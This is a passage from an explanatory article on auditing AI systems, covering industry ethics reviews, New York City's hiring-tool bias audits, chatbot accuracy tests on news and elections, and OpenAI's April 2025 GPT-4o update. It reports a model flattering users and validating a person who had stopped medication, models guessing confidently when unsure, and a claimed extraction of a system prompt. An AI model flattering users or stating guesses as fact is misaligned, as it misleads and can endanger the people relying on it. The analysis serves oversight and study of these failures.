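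These tactics work, but they influence which problems get attention. Some of the social media staff looked for fixes that would "still keep people on the platform" or even increase engagement. A fix that reduced engagement would have been much harder to get approved. One manager said there was "virtually no way" to pursue fairness work that addressed no near-term legal risk and would hurt the product's results. Ahlawat and colleagues call the outcome "minimum viable ethics", after the "minimum viable product", the most basic version of a product that a company can release.

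### Where formal review helped

Both studies also report more encouraging cases. Ali and colleagues' interviewees had good experiences when a team consulted them while it was still developing its idea, because their suggestions could then affect the whole design. A few worked at companies that required an impact assessment at the start of development. If the assessment identified a "sensitive use", a committee had to approve the product, much as in Microsoft's process. The interviewees mostly liked this system and said it caught problems staff would otherwise have missed.

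Ahlawat and colleagues describe the most developed version, in which reviews took place at several checkpoints and named people had to approve each stage. Senior leaders read the documents closely enough to ask whether a team had cherry-picked its data. The company required essential changes before release and allowed teams to postpone others. At one company the reviews began as a voluntary service, with ethics staff "banging on virtual doors" to find teams that would use it, and became compulsory once leaders supported them.

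A compulsory review gives ethics staff a place in the discussion and makes them harder for a product team to ignore, but it doesn't necessarily give them the final decision. The scientist who was told that the findings didn't matter worked at a company with clear AI guidelines and a formal release process.

### What has changed since 2023

Responsible-AI work in industry has become more professional. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. Five of its nine authors work at Microsoft Research. The earlier studies describe lone enthusiasts who improvised checks, while those from 2023 onwards more often describe specialist jobs, routine fairness tests and compulsory checklists. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they felt that AI ethics had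 become more important.

Evidence that ethics staff have gained authority is harder to find. More than 120 of the 161 studies report that companies give responsible-AI work a lower priority than other AI development. That count covers the whole period, so it can't show a trend, but studies from 2024 and 2025 still describe staff who have time for only superficial bias checks. Deng and colleagues also cite recent reports of leaders resisting work that would cost money or delay a launch. Most of the research is based on interviews, and only two of the studies ran controlled experiments, so it provides little evidence on whether the newer procedures have made products less harmful.

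Getting staff to use existing responsible-AI (RAI) procedures may matter more than adding new ones. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), researchers set out to improve the checklists, templates and audits at one technology organisation. They concluded that the more urgent problem was that staff felt the process had little to do with them and resisted using it.

Professional training can be an obstacle as well as commercial pressure. Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, interviewed 14 people who worked on AI systems to combat human trafficking, some in companies and others in policing, research or support for survivors. Many were strongly committed to preventing harm, but they narrowed or postponed some ethical concerns, partly because their professions had taught them to look for different things. An investigator may think first about evidence for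 a prosecution, and a support worker about a survivor's safety.

Deng and colleagues found that the available tools still focus on model outputs and help much less with earlier decisions, such as what problem a system should solve. Practitioners who work on chatbots also lack good ways to test for emotional manipulation. Some companies have begun to count responsible-AI work in performance targets. Deng and colleagues give the example of a target for producing high-quality documentation, which a team could meet without making its product any safer.

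## Bias audits of hiring software in New York City

Microsoft and Twitter reviewed their own systems voluntarily, but New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021, forbids employers to screen people with certain kinds of hiring software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Enforcement began in July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), the law was the first in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

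### Which tools the law covers, and who decides

The law applies to "automated employment decision tools", which use machine learning or statistics to score, rank or classify applicants for a job or promotion. A program that rates applicants' CVs could count, but one that searches a CV database for people to invite doesn't, because those people haven't applied yet. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, gives this and other guidance in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The law covers jobs based at least part of the time at an office in the city, and remote jobs attached to such an office. Employment agencies in the city must also comply.

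The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool meets this test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means. For example, the law covers software that removes people who aren't a "good fit" after recruiters have chosen them for interview. If the software instead produces a score that counts exactly as much as the recruiter's opinion, the law doesn't cover it.

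Employers make this judgement themselves, so two employers could use identical software and only one might commission an audit. The employer is responsible even if it rents the tool, although the vendor may arrange the audit and several customers may pool their data. The auditor can't work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either, and can't have helped to build or use the tool. The city doesn't approve auditors, and employers hire their own, which makes this a commissioned audit.

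The employer must post a summary on its website with the date of the audit, the source of the data, and the results for each group. It must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before it uses the tool. An employer that breaks these rules can be fined between $500 and $1,500 per violation per day. The law does not penalise an employer for a bad result or require it to stop using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

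### The impact ratio

The required calculation is simple. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool passes. Its impact ratio is

*the group's selection rate / the highest selection rate of any group*

If a tool passes 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the selection rates are 40% and 30%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor calculates impact ratios for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and combinations such as Hispanic women.

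The underlying standard is demographic parity, as in Twitter's audit. US regulators use a rule of thumb called the "four-fifths rule", under which a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate. The women's ratio of 0.75 would fail, but it wouldn't prove discrimination. With only 100 applicants in each group, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in seven. Local Law 144 sets neither a minimum ratio nor a standard of statistical significance.

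The ratio does not measure whether a tool can identify good employees, and an auditor can complete a New York bias audit without checking this. Software that picked applicants by lottery would score close to 1.0, given enough applicants. A sound test of a skill the job requires, on the other hand, could produce a ratio below 0.8. A commenter on the city's draft rules objected in *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* that the audit treated any difference in scores between groups as bias without considering whether the scores were valid. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) criticises fairness audits for often assuming that the tool is competent. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that the question under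 civil rights law for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires.

The city doesn't require audits to cover age or disability. In 2023 the EEOC settled its first case about algorithmic hiring bias, which concerned software that automatically rejected older applicants but could still have had perfect impact ratios for sex and race.

The ratio also depends on how recruiters use the scores. If they interview only the top twentieth of applicants, equal shares above the median are little comfort. And employers that hire for different jobs may pool their data, which can hide large gaps, as in this invented example:

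| | Group A passed | Group B passed | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales jobs | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Warehouse jobs | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 |
| All jobs | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.00 |

The tool fails the four-fifths rule for both jobs but gets a perfect score overall. This can also happen in practice. In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Dunham (2026) reported on a Stanford study of how hiring tools can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role.

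### What employers published

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for evidence that employers were complying. The students searched the websites and job-site profiles of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined applicant might. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers.

They confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit report. The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the figures may not hold for employers such as warehouses or restaurants. The students also didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers sent by email.

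These numbers are low, but they don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer with no published audit might not use such a tool, might not know about the law, or might consider itself exempt. It might still be waiting for an auditor, or have chosen to keep a finished audit private. It might also have sent its notices by email, or posted the documents where nobody could find them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders see no sign of compliance and can't tell whether the law applies. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

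Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. But employers left out a fifth of the ratios, as the rules allow when a group makes up less than 2% of the data, and most of the omitted ratios were for indigenous people. Employers may also be withholding bad results. In a companion study, people who worked for audit firms said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down a report showing two ratios below 0.8, though they couldn't find out why.

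An employer could have a sensible legal reason not to publish its audit results. A published ratio of 0.7 would be useful evidence for someone suing for discrimination, and the lawsuit could cost far more than the fine for one continuing violation, which can't exceed $547,500 a year. Burrows describes how the Trump administration is attacking the rules on disparate impact, which cover practices that look neutral but disadvantage a protected group. The risk may now be smaller in federal cases as a result, but state and city laws still apply.

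### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had relied mainly on complaints and received very few. When the state's auditors rang 311, the city's public hotline, to make test complaints, 75% of their calls never reached the department. One caller came away with advice to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (They write for DCI, a consultancy that offers help with such audits.)

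The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits, and it found one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, some concerning the auditor's independence or the data used. Because all of these companies had published audits, the comparison does not show how many others should have published one.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it depended on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to route complaints properly and review audits more thoroughly. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate fully the potential violations the state's auditors had identified. Applicants rarely know how an employer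 weighs a score, so a system that relies on their complaints will miss most violations even if every complaint reaches the department.

The requirements had not changed by August 2026, when Cunningham and Witt described them for employers in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Enforcement may become stricter. Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took charge of the department at the start of 2026, and the mayor has since given it more money, staff and technical expertise. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) names algorithmic decision-making as one of Levine's early priorities and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Pricing and subscriptions are also priorities, so the department will have to divide its attention between them and hiring software.

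Illinois and Connecticut have chosen different rules. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, whether or not anyone has audited it. From October 2027, Connecticut will require employers to tell people about automated tools but won't require bias audits. Connecticut courts may consider an employer's anti-bias testing when deciding a discrimination claim, which gives employers a reason to test and to keep the results. New York City's law offers no such protection to an employer that honestly publishes a poor ratio.

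### The pymetrics audit

Before New York passed its law, the vendor pymetrics had let outsiders inspect its software much more closely. Its screening service used twelve online games adapted from psychology experiments. Pymetrics trained a model on how 50 to 100 of a client's best-performing employees played the games, and the model then recommended applicants who played like them. Before releasing a model, pymetrics tested it on a separate group of past players, typically more than 10,000, who had given their race and sex. If any group's impact ratio was below 0.8, company policy required pymetrics to find another model or abandon the project.

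In summer 2020, a team from Northeastern University checked whether the company did what it claimed. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues call this a "cooperative audit" in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021). The auditors saw the source code, internal manuals, working files from seven client projects, and the full data for one of those projects. They also watched an employee build and release a model. An auditor hired by a New York employer usually can't see a vendor's training data or how its software works internally.

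Pymetrics funded the audit through a grant to the university, paid in full before it saw the findings. The auditors could publish unfavourable results after giving the company 30 days to fix any problems. The lead auditor, Christo Wilson, agreed not to work for a competitor. He posted the contract, the budget and a lightly redacted final report online in *Algorithm Audits*. Four pymetrics employees co-authored the 2021 paper but didn't write or alter the audit's methods or results.

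The auditors first confirmed that the code calculated the impact ratio correctly and that the models didn't use race or sex as inputs. They then tried to get a biased model past the test by manipulating the data as a client might, but couldn't. For example, a client might submit data only from employees in one demographic group, or have one person play the games 50 times and present the results as coming from 50 employees.

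The process was weaker where it depended on people, because the software did not stop a data scientist from releasing an untested model. Pymetrics relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable protection.

In the last test, the auditors checked whether missing data had distorted the results. Some groups skipped more games than others, and pymetrics filled the gaps with the median value for all players. The ratios barely changed when the auditors filled the gaps in other ways. The model they examined met the four-fifths rule when a client accepted anywhere from the top half to the top fifth of applicants, but the audit gave no such assurance for a client that interviewed only the top tenth.

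Wilson and colleagues concluded that pymetrics had passed, subject to the limits they had set out. They had agreed beforehand not to question the four-fifths rule or examine combinations of race and sex, which New York later required auditors to report. They also didn't investigate whether the games measured real abilities or whether those abilities mattered for the job, because as computer scientists they felt unqualified to judge. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) presents the audit as a favourable example of accountability, and pymetrics did keep the specific promise it had made. But an applicant rejected because of a computer game might care more about whether the game measured real abilities that mattered for the job.

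### Is a narrow test better than none?

Wilson and colleagues defend the narrow scope of their pymetrics audit, attributing much of its success to the company having already written down practices that an outsider could check objectively. Without a criterion agreed in advance, a company can dispute any unfavourable finding. The impact ratio is also easy to calculate, and another auditor with the same data should get the same answer. The ratio can expose a large gap that nobody had thought to look for.

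The alternative to software is often a person whose decisions nobody audits. No law requires New York employers to publish impact ratios for their human recruiters, so an applicant who sees a ratio of 0.75 for a tool can't know whether a person would have been fairer. Wright and colleagues criticise the law but think it can still do some good by making employers measure what their tools do and discuss whether they need them. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city. The researchers couldn't say whether such changes reduce discrimination.

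These arguments apply better to pymetrics than to New York. At pymetrics, a failed test stopped the model's release. A New York employer with a bad result can keep using the tool. It can also avoid publishing the result by giving the score a little less weight, or withhold it and risk a fine. Wright and colleagues suggest setting a minimum ratio, collecting the audits in one public place, and covering every tool that scores or ranks applicants, however employers say they use it.

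With a minimum ratio, software that failed the audit could not be launched. Vendors would then probably do what pymetrics did and search for the most accurate model that passes. That would limit how unequal the results could be, but the model would still favour candidates who resemble the employees a client already rates highly. If managers had rated whoever stayed latest at the office highly, the software could learn to favour similar people, in equal proportions from every group.

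## Accuracy tests of chatbots

To test a chatbot's accuracy, auditors must know the right answer to every question and decide how bad an answer has to be before it counts as an error. New York's auditors, by contrast, can calculate an impact ratio without knowing which applicants deserved the job. Broadcasters and non-profits have run several large independent accuracy audits of chatbots' answers about news and voting.

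### How an accuracy audit works

In June 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a non-profit research group, tested six companies' AI models on US voting rules. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) describes the method in enough detail to show where the testers had to use their judgement.

After asking current and former election officials what voters want to know, the researchers wrote 15 ordinary questions for each of ten states, on topics such as registration and postal voting. They added five leading questions per state, based on false or misleading claims about topics such as voting machines. They asked every question in English and Spanish and collected 2,400 answers. Because they picked states where election rules had recently changed or were in dispute, the results are probably worse than a national average would be.

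Before grading, the testers used official sources to write a reference answer to each ordinary question. These answers included deadlines, exceptions and pending changes in the law. A chatbot's answer can fall short in more ways when the reference answer is more detailed.

They then asked each model each question once per language, with web search on and no earlier conversation. Models' answers vary at random, so a second run would have given somewhat different results. On the ordinary questions in English, xAI's Grok 4.3 gave accurate and complete answers 66% of the time, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 64%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 89%. With 150 such questions, chance could easily explain the gap between Grok and Sonnet, but not the gap between either of them and GPT-5.5.

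An AI model compared the answers to the ordinary questions with the reference answers and flagged possible faults. Seven analysts then sorted the answers into categories: accurate and complete, incomplete or ambiguous, outdated, inaccurate, or declined. An AI model sorted the answers to the leading questions, and analysts checked 5% of its work.

The reported error rate depends heavily on which faults are counted. In English, 16% of the answers to ordinary questions were incomplete, 6% were outdated and 6% were inaccurate. De la Fuente and colleagues report that 29% of answers had some fault (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding) and that 12% could seriously mislead a voter. The 12% figure leaves out incomplete answers, although the researchers' definition of "incomplete" covers omissions that could lead to a rejected ballot or a missed deadline. Other errors were clear-cut,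 such as when Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the election date as 4 November, a day late.

The models did much better on the leading questions. They rejected most of the false claims, and none endorsed more than 4%. A chatbot can be good at refuting a conspiracy theory about voting machines and still get the registration deadline wrong, so a single accuracy score for "elections" would hide that difference.

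A model's answers can change over time because the web pages it searches have changed, or because the company has altered its instructions without announcing it. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, recommend asking the same questions every day or week. Their project, AI Watchman, does this weekly. In September 2025, while Texas legislators debated a bill on abortion medication, it recorded a rise in GPT-5's refusals to answer questions about abortion, and the rate returned to normal a week later. A one-off audit would probably have missed the change, though the weekly record can't show whether OpenAI caused it on purpose.

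Monitoring chatbots' answers on a large scale takes a lot of work, and it has to be done at the time because the answers can't be collected later. During the 2024 presidential campaign, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology put 12,000 questions to a dozen models almost daily and collected more than 16 million answers, according to Fortune (2025).

### The broadcasters' test of news answers

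The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, joined the BBC in testing how chatbots answer questions about the news. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU and BBC, 2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 shared questions to the free versions of four chatbots in May and June 2025. The questions came from real audiences, but the testers also asked the chatbots to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible, which few ordinary users would do.

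Journalists from the same broadcasters graded 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, whether the answer separated opinion from fact, and whether it added a slant that its sources didn't have. For each criterion, they recorded no issues, some issues or significant issues. The EBU and BBC define a significant issue as one that could materially mislead the user. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers and some kind of issue in 81%.

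| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini looks far worse than the others, mainly because it often cited a page that didn't support its claim, or cited nothing. The four assistants were almost equal on accuracy, with significant issues in 18% to 22% of answers.

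Many of the factual errors were outdated claims. Weeks after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all told some testers that he was still pope, and Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date of his death. Error rates also varied so much by subject that a different choice of questions could have changed the headline figure substantially. Excluding sourcing problems, the journalists found significant issues in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and in 47% of answers about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar.

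The broadcasters also have a stake in the result. AI assistants compete with them for audiences, and the report calls for publishers to have more control over how AI companies use their work. The answers about the pope are wrong regardless of the broadcasters' interests. But one of the shared questions was whether Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, is a dictator, and no reference answer can settle how much context a good reply needs. The accuracy ratings are therefore stronger evidence than the ratings for context or slant.

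The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier. In the BBC's samples, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in the first round to 37% in the second, too large a drop to be chance. Inaccuracy fell from 31% to 25%, which could be chance given the sample sizes of 362 and 237 answers. The BBC had used paid versions of some assistants in the first round and free versions in the second, so the comparison may understate the improvement. EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. The published figures describe the assistants of mid-2025, when ChatGPT's free version ran on GPT-4o.

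### Voting questions before the 2026 midterms

Companies used to keep their chatbots from discussing elections. Metaxa and Engler note that Google restricted what Gemini would say about the 2024 elections in the United States and India. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude were starting to answer questions about the midterms.

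*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) gives interim results from a test of seven services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. Gardner founded Innovating for the Public Good, the non-profit that commissioned the test from the firm Dewey Digital. The testers collected more than 150,000 answers about voting rules and the candidates in 63 close races. They took the wording of their questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so the questions resemble what people type into a search box, but perhaps not what they would ask a chatbot.

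In a sample from October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, try to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step. About voting, Claude gave wrong or outdated answers one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten.

These rates may not match what voters saw. Gardner doesn't say in the announcement whether the testers used the chatbots' apps or their developer interfaces, which programmers use to connect software to a model. The ISD researchers used developer interfaces for five of their six models and typed their questions into Meta's chatbot by hand because Meta offered no comparable interface. De la Fuente and colleagues warn that a developer interface may lack the instructions, filters and election safeguards that a company builds into its app. If so, a company that relies heavily on those safeguards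 would look worse in the test than its app is in practice.

ISD didn't put the same questions to a model through both its app and its developer interface, so the results don't measure how much the choice of interface affects the answers. ISD's test placed Claude well below ChatGPT, and the researchers reached both through developer interfaces. The interface could explain that gap only if Anthropic relied more than OpenAI on safeguards in its app.

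Both tests found that chatbots performed worse in Spanish than in English. In ISD's test, 55% of answers in Spanish were accurate and complete, compared with 71% in English. In Gardner's, 32% of attempts to ask a voting question in Spanish ended in a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

A third test gave a much higher error rate. The company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions on news topics, and nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). By that measure, a long answer with one wrong detail counts as a failure. The three tests asked different questions and defined errors differently, so comparing chatbots within one test is safer than comparing percentages between tests.

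### How a scoring rule rewards guessing

The assistants in the broadcasters' test refused to answer only 0.5% of questions, down from 3% in the BBC's first round. The EBU and BBC also cite NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news. It found that chatbots' non-response rate fell from 31% to zero in the year to August 2025, while false information became more common in their answers.

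For a possible explanation, the broadcasters turned to a paper written mostly by OpenAI researchers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the usual tests teach models to guess. ("Hallucinations" are plausible falsehoods that a model states as fact.)

The errors begin in pretraining, when a model learns the patterns of language from a vast body of text. Spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't, so a model can't work out a birthday that it has barely seen. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions,

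*rate of false output ≳ 2 × rate of misjudging whether a statement is valid*

where the second rate comes from an imaginary test in which half the statements are valid and half are errors. Suppose a model has no idea when someone was born. It would misjudge about half of the proposed dates, which is no better than tossing a coin. If it had to produce a date itself, it would nearly always be wrong, because there are 364 wrong dates for every right one. A related result gives a rough minimum for such errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage.

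A model could avoid these errors by admitting that it doesn't know. Companies continue training models after this first stage, partly to reduce false answers, but they also want high scores on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its instructions suggested that "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer containing a falsehood.

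Suppose a right answer scores 1, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" scores 0. A model that is 30% sure of an answer can expect 0.3 points from guessing and nothing from abstaining, so it should guess. The same is true at 1%. Now suppose an error costs 3 points. Guessing is worth

*0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8*

and the model should abstain.

In general, let *t* be how confident a model should be before it answers. Kalai and colleagues propose deducting *t / (1 − t)* points for an error. A model that is right with probability *p* then gains from answering only if

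*p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t) > 0*

which simplifies to *p > t*. A threshold of 75% gives the penalty of 3 used above (the paper misprints it as 2), and a threshold of 90% gives a penalty of 9.

Whether a model guesses when unsure can greatly affect its ranking. In this invented example, two models can correctly answer the same 50 questions out of 100 and have 30% confidence in their answer to each of the others. On those, one responds that it is unsure and the other always guesses.

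| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score if errors cost nothing | Score if errors cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Guessing model | 65 | 35 | 0 | 65 | −40 |

The guessing model scores 15 points higher on an ordinary leaderboard. A company that trained its models to rank higher on that leaderboard would be training them to guess, even if it also ran a separate test for hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change the scoring of the main benchmarks instead of adding more specialised tests. Web search doesn't remove the problem, because a model still gains by guessing when its search finds nothing useful.

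They also want the instructions for each question to state the threshold, so that the required level of caution is clear. Testers can then check whether the model answers less often and makes fewer errors as the threshold rises.

The proposal has limits, some of which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. It treats all errors alike, although a wrong polling date does more harm than a wrong date for a film. They say that a penalty based on real harm would be ideal but impractical, because it would depend on the user and the situation. A heavy penalty could also make a chatbot decline to answer too often, and the Spanish speakers in Gardner's test already got no answer about a third of the time. A better benchmark also doesn't help much if the company gives more weight to another goal, such as users' ratings, and users prefer a confident answer.

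Outside audits treat refusals differently. The EBU and BBC left refusals out of their totals, so an assistant could have improved its result by declining the hardest questions. In ISD's test, a refusal would have lowered the share of accurate answers as much as an error. Neither test used a confidence threshold, and neither could give a chatbot credit for appropriately referring a voter to the county election office instead of answering.

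### What a correct answer can still get wrong

A chatbot can mislead people without saying anything false. If a voter asked about a ballot measure and got five true arguments in favour and one weak argument against, a grader who checked each statement would find no errors. The broadcasters' journalists could mark the answer down for missing context, which is one reason to keep that category even though it depends on judgement. The States United Democracy Center, which also tested chatbots on election questions, found that technically accurate answers could still fail to direct voters to official sources.

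Chatbots can also persuade people with facts. Metaxa and Engler describe a study of 19 models and more than 700 political issues, in which answers packed with factual claims were the most persuasive. Training and instructions that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. An accuracy test would detect the drop in accuracy, but it couldn't show how far a chatbot had moved people's opinions with true claims.

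Flattery is even harder to grade, because a chatbot that tells a novelist her manuscript is brilliant has made no claim that anyone can look up. Testers need separate measures for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth or their interests. OpenAI had none among its launch tests when it released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. Even careful auditors can have trouble telling flattery from tact. When ISD graded responses to misleading claims, its highest category was for replies that corrected the user, pointed to a reliable source and affirmed the values behind the question, such as a wish for fair elections. That is probably a good way to talk to a suspicious voter, but a model trained to score well on affirmation might learn to affirm much more than the user's values.

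BBC research found that just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately. Polished answers may encourage misplaced trust. Forum AI said that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were also the most likely to contain buried errors, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). ISD, by contrast, found no clear link between a model's citations and its accuracy. Either way, users can't judge an answer's accuracy by how well sourced it looks. If a chatbot's error rate falls from 20% to 5%, people may stop checking its answers and believe a larger share of the remaining errors.

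Most of these tests also examine one answer at a time. ISD asked every question without any conversation history, which made the comparison fair but unlike ordinary use. People ask follow-up questions, argue, and return to a chatbot that may draw on earlier conversations. De la Fuente and colleagues think a long exchange about a false claim could shift a model towards the user's view. In *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, Hsu reported that researchers are studying how answers differ between users. The researchers said it was too early to draw firm conclusions about bias or accuracy.

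Researchers would have to follow the same people for months to learn how conversations with a chatbot affect what they believe, whom else they consult and how often they return to it. A chatbot could answer every factual question correctly and still leave someone more isolated, or more certain of a mistaken view of a family quarrel, for which a test would have no reference answer.

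## OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The company withdrew the update within days because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of how the update got through the company's checks.

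OpenAI found that the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), a critical review by four former US government technology officials, cites a user who said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. The model reportedly replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully". A check for factual errors would not have flagged that reply.

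### How user feedback changed the model

OpenAI updates a chat model by training it further, first on examples of ideal answers and then with reinforcement learning, which scores each response using several reward signals. These signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. The weight of each signal affects what the model learns.

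The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI considers this data useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But a thumbs-up may only mean that someone enjoyed the answer. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI doesn't say what the primary signal measures or how much weight any signal had.

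An invented example shows how this can happen. A user asks about a poor business plan, and the model writes one frank answer and one flattering answer. The primary signal gives the frank answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5. User feedback gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If feedback has weight *w* and the primary signal has the rest, the frank answer's lead is

*(1 − w) × 0.3 − w × 0.5*

With a weight of 0.2 on feedback, the frank answer leads by 0.14. Raising the weight to 0.4 puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.02, and training starts to favour flattery. The frank answer still scores higher on the primary signal by the same margin as before, but feedback now outweighs that margin.

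OpenAI tests many small adjustments independently and then combines them in one model, so changes that look good separately can still fail together. For example, two adjustments might each push the model slightly towards pleasing the user, but make it flatter only when combined. The April update also included changes to memory and fresher data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that each change may have contributed to the model's sycophancy. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

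The model's system prompt, or standing instructions, may also have contributed. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompt and found the line "Try to match the user's vibe". OpenAI didn't confirm the wording in its post-mortem, but Georgetown Law quotes Aidan McLaughlin, who designed models at OpenAI, as saying the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects.

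### Four checkpoints

OpenAI reviewed candidate models in four ways before releasing them widely. It describes only some of the safety evaluations as blocking.

| Checkpoint | What it examined | Could it block a release? | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Answers to fixed sets of prompts, covering maths, coding, chat, personality and usefulness | OpenAI doesn't describe them as blocking | Generally good |
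| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | How the model seemed to experienced staff who spent a long time talking to it | Not by itself; the testers' opinions informed the decision | Some testers said it felt slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm that a malicious user could do; also answers on topics such as suicide and health | Yes, but tests of hallucination and deception mostly tracked progress | No failure reported |
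| Small A/B tests | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers, and patterns of use | OpenAI doesn't describe them as blocking | Users liked it |

The safety evaluations can include red teaming and checks for severe dangers, such as help with making biological weapons. OpenAI reserves these for its most advanced models and for risky new products. It doesn't say whether the April update went through them. The company expected the update to be "fairly subtle" and didn't plan a prominent announcement.

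The tests that could block the release mostly covered deliberate misuse, but a sycophantic model can also harm users who have no bad intentions and may be delighted with its answers.

OpenAI had known about this risk. Its staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and the Model Spec included a rule against it. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on a chatbot, but their work was not part of the release process. OpenAI did not require models to pass a test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

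### The decision to release

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, gives a fuller account of the decision. It draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

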